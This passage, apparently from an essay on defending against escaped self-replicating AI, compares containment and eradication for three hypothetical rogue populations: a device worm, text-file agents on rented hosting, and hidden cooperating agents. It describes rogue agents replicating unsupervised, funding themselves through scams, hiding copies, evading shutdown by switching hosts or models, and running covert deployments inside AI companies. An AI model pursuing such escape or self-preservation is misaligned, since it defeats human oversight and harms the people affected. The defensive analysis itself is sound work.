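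Some writers would extend hardening to much more capable AI. Gruetzemacher suggests robots that stop working without regular authorisation from equipment under human control, and power stations that people can shut down by hand even if every computer is compromised. These defences are meant to rely on physical and mathematical limits that an AI can't get around, however intelligent it is. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that such defences would also work against a person or government using an obedient AI to seize power.

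The case for the second approach, sparing some copies, is much weaker. Neither Gruetzemacher nor Vermeer proposes it, and Clark's white blood cells would attack rogue agents, not preserve the weaker ones. Doctors spare sensitive tumour cells because they have no other way to slow the resistant ones. They can't make the surrounding tissue uninhabitable for cancer, but defenders can often block every copy from a machine at once.

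Sparing some copies could make sense only if all of the following were true:

- The visible and stealthy copies compete for the same machines, and most of those machines are already infected.
- The two kinds don't exchange methods, perhaps because they come from rival makers.
- The spared copies do little harm and won't become stealthy later.
- Nobody can fix the machines or occupy them with something harmless.

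That combination is unlikely. Old devices infected by several rival botnets might come closest, since the devices' makers have stopped issuing updates. Even then, disconnecting a device would usually be better than leaving a worm on it.

Defenders may have another reason to leave a few copies running, one that doesn't rely on competition. Watching those copies could reveal where others are and how they communicate. But this is useful only until defenders are ready to attack.

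### Three possible populations

The balance between containment and eradication depends on what kind of AI escapes. The answers below are inferences from the theory and from laboratory tests.

| Population | Approach that fits | Main reason | Fact that would reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slow worm of small models on household devices | Containment by hardening | Nobody can reach every device, and each copy can do little | A way to clean or disconnect nearly all the devices at once |
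| Agents that copy only text files and rent a commercial model | Early elimination | The agents depend on companies that can cut them off | Agents that run well on open-weight models and on hosting that nobody can shut down |
| A hidden population of highly capable, cooperating agents | Eradication in one coordinated operation | Nobody can be sure of keeping the harm tolerable | Good evidence that some copies are out of reach but can be kept powerless |

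A slow-spreading worm made up of small AI models on cheap devices would be a nuisance, possibly a serious one, since botnets on such devices already flood websites with traffic. But it would have little computing power, so people could tolerate it for some time while they made the devices more secure.

Eradication would probably fail, because owners rarely clean their devices and some manufacturers never update them. The case for containment here rests on that difficulty. Attempting eradication would still do little harm, because the worm has no large group of visible copies that keeps a stealthier group in check. Internet providers and owners should therefore remove whatever copies they can.

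Elimination would become the better aim if manufacturers or internet providers could reach nearly every infected device on the same day, or if the infections caused greater harm. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to keep improving, so a level of infection that is tolerable this year may not be tolerable in two years. A government that chose containment would therefore have to keep checking what the copies could do.

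**Agents that copy text.** *Personality Self-Replicators* describes a population of agents that can replicate without moving a model's weights. OpenClaw, an open-source program that drew wide attention in early 2026, lets a language model work as a long-running agent. Each OpenClaw agent differs from the others in a set of text files, of about 50 kilobytes, that describe its personality and aims. The agent sends its requests to a model that runs elsewhere, usually on the servers of a company that charges for it.

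Such an agent would replicate by renting a server, downloading OpenClaw, copying its text files across and starting the new instance. In the post's harmless example, an owner tells her agent to do this, and it uses her hosting account while she sleeps. Replication becomes dangerous when no human is supervising the copy. The copy would have to cover its own costs, perhaps through freelance work, cryptocurrency or scams, although some hosting is free. An agent that did nothing obviously illegal would look like any other small web service that uses a language model.

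The post identifies four ways to stop these agents. Hosting companies can shut down their servers, model companies can refuse their requests, financial companies can block their money, and security experts can exploit flaws in the software the agents run on. But an agent can move to another host, switch to another model or use a new cryptocurrency, and developers repair the flaws that experts exploit.

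The logic of combination therapy applies here. Suppose there are 10,000 agents, and one in 100 can survive losing its host, one in 100 losing its model, and one in 100 losing its money. If these abilities are independent and defenders cut off all three at once, the expected number of survivors is 0.01. If only the model companies cut the agents off at first, about 100 survive and can multiply back to 10,000, all now able to switch models. The real fractions may be much higher, since changing to another model may require little more than a new setting, but acting on all three at once would still work better than acting on them in turn.

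According to the post, defenders should be able to suppress such a population early on, but this may become much harder or even impossible once selection has acted on it for a while. The post therefore recommends that hosts, model companies and financial services prepare in advance. They also need a way to tell rogue agents from the many legitimate ones that work in the same way, because a broad block would harm ordinary users, much as a high dose of a toxic drug harms a patient.

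An agent running an open-weight model on computers that no company controls would be beyond the reach of both model companies and hosts, like a cell with a mutation that makes it resistant to two drugs. When the post appeared, only the most sophisticated models could work as long-running agents, and its author thought a service offering hosting beyond human control might exist within a year. Open-weight models have improved since then, so the period in which elimination is fairly easy may be short. After that, these agents would be more like the slow worm, though they would run on better computers.

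The harm these rogue agents are likely to cause is also limited. The post compares them to computer viruses and predicts mostly scams, spam and wasted computing power. It suggests that they could serve as a rehearsal for more dangerous populations. Defenders can learn by studying captured agents in a laboratory, though, so the value of a rehearsal is no reason to let the agents spread.

Highly capable agents that cooperate are the hardest to contain, because containment requires knowing roughly how many there are and what they can do, and they could hide both. They would share methods, so visible copies would not hold stealthy ones back. They could also prepare while they were being tolerated. If containment carried a 5% yearly risk of disaster, eradication would be worth attempting even with a fairly low chance of success, as long as a failed attempt would not make matters much worse.

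The size of the most capable models still helps defenders. Nolan reports that some are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes, which would fill the memory of more than 60 H100 chips. Cybersecurity experts told Live Science that moving even hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). One did not think a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could currently replicate itself.

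A rogue copy inside an AI company might not have to move the weights. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, METR concluded in a 2026 report that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments inside AI companies. METR placed a tester, David Rein, inside Anthropic, where he found several weaknesses that a model could exploit. Small deployments are far from a population spread across the world, but such a population might start from them.

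A rogue AI would be easiest to destroy soon after it escapes. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable system has escaped control but before it has set up copies elsewhere, when it still depends on computers that people can identify. If a search has a 99% chance of finding any given copy, the chance of missing at least one is about 5% with five copies, 18% with 20 and 87% with 200. These figures assume that the copies hide independently. If they all hide in the same way, a search that misses one may miss most of them, and the searchers might wrongly believe they had succeeded.

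A partial attack is especially risky against rogue AI, because the surviving copies would learn how defenders had found the others. Defenders would do better to locate as many copies as they can before removing any, unless the copies are about to do serious harm or are spreading faster than anyone can find them.

Gruetzemacher and Vermeer suggest attacking in different orders. Gruetzemacher would cut off networks and computing power before hunting for surviving copies. In Vermeer's example, hunter/killer AI or a similar tool comes before an internet shutdown, which then limits further spread. Cutting the networks first would stop copies from warning one another, but it would also stop the hunting AI from reaching them. Gruetzemacher's order therefore seems better when people can search the machines directly, as they could in a few data centres, while Vermeer's seems better when the copies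 are scattered across many countries.

Eradication would stop being the right aim if some copies were clearly beyond reach and a failed attack would provoke them into doing much more harm. The best choice then would be to keep them away from computing power, money and machinery for as long as necessary. This form of containment would try to make every surviving copy as weak as possible, as HIV treatment does with the virus, and would not rely on some copies to restrain the others.
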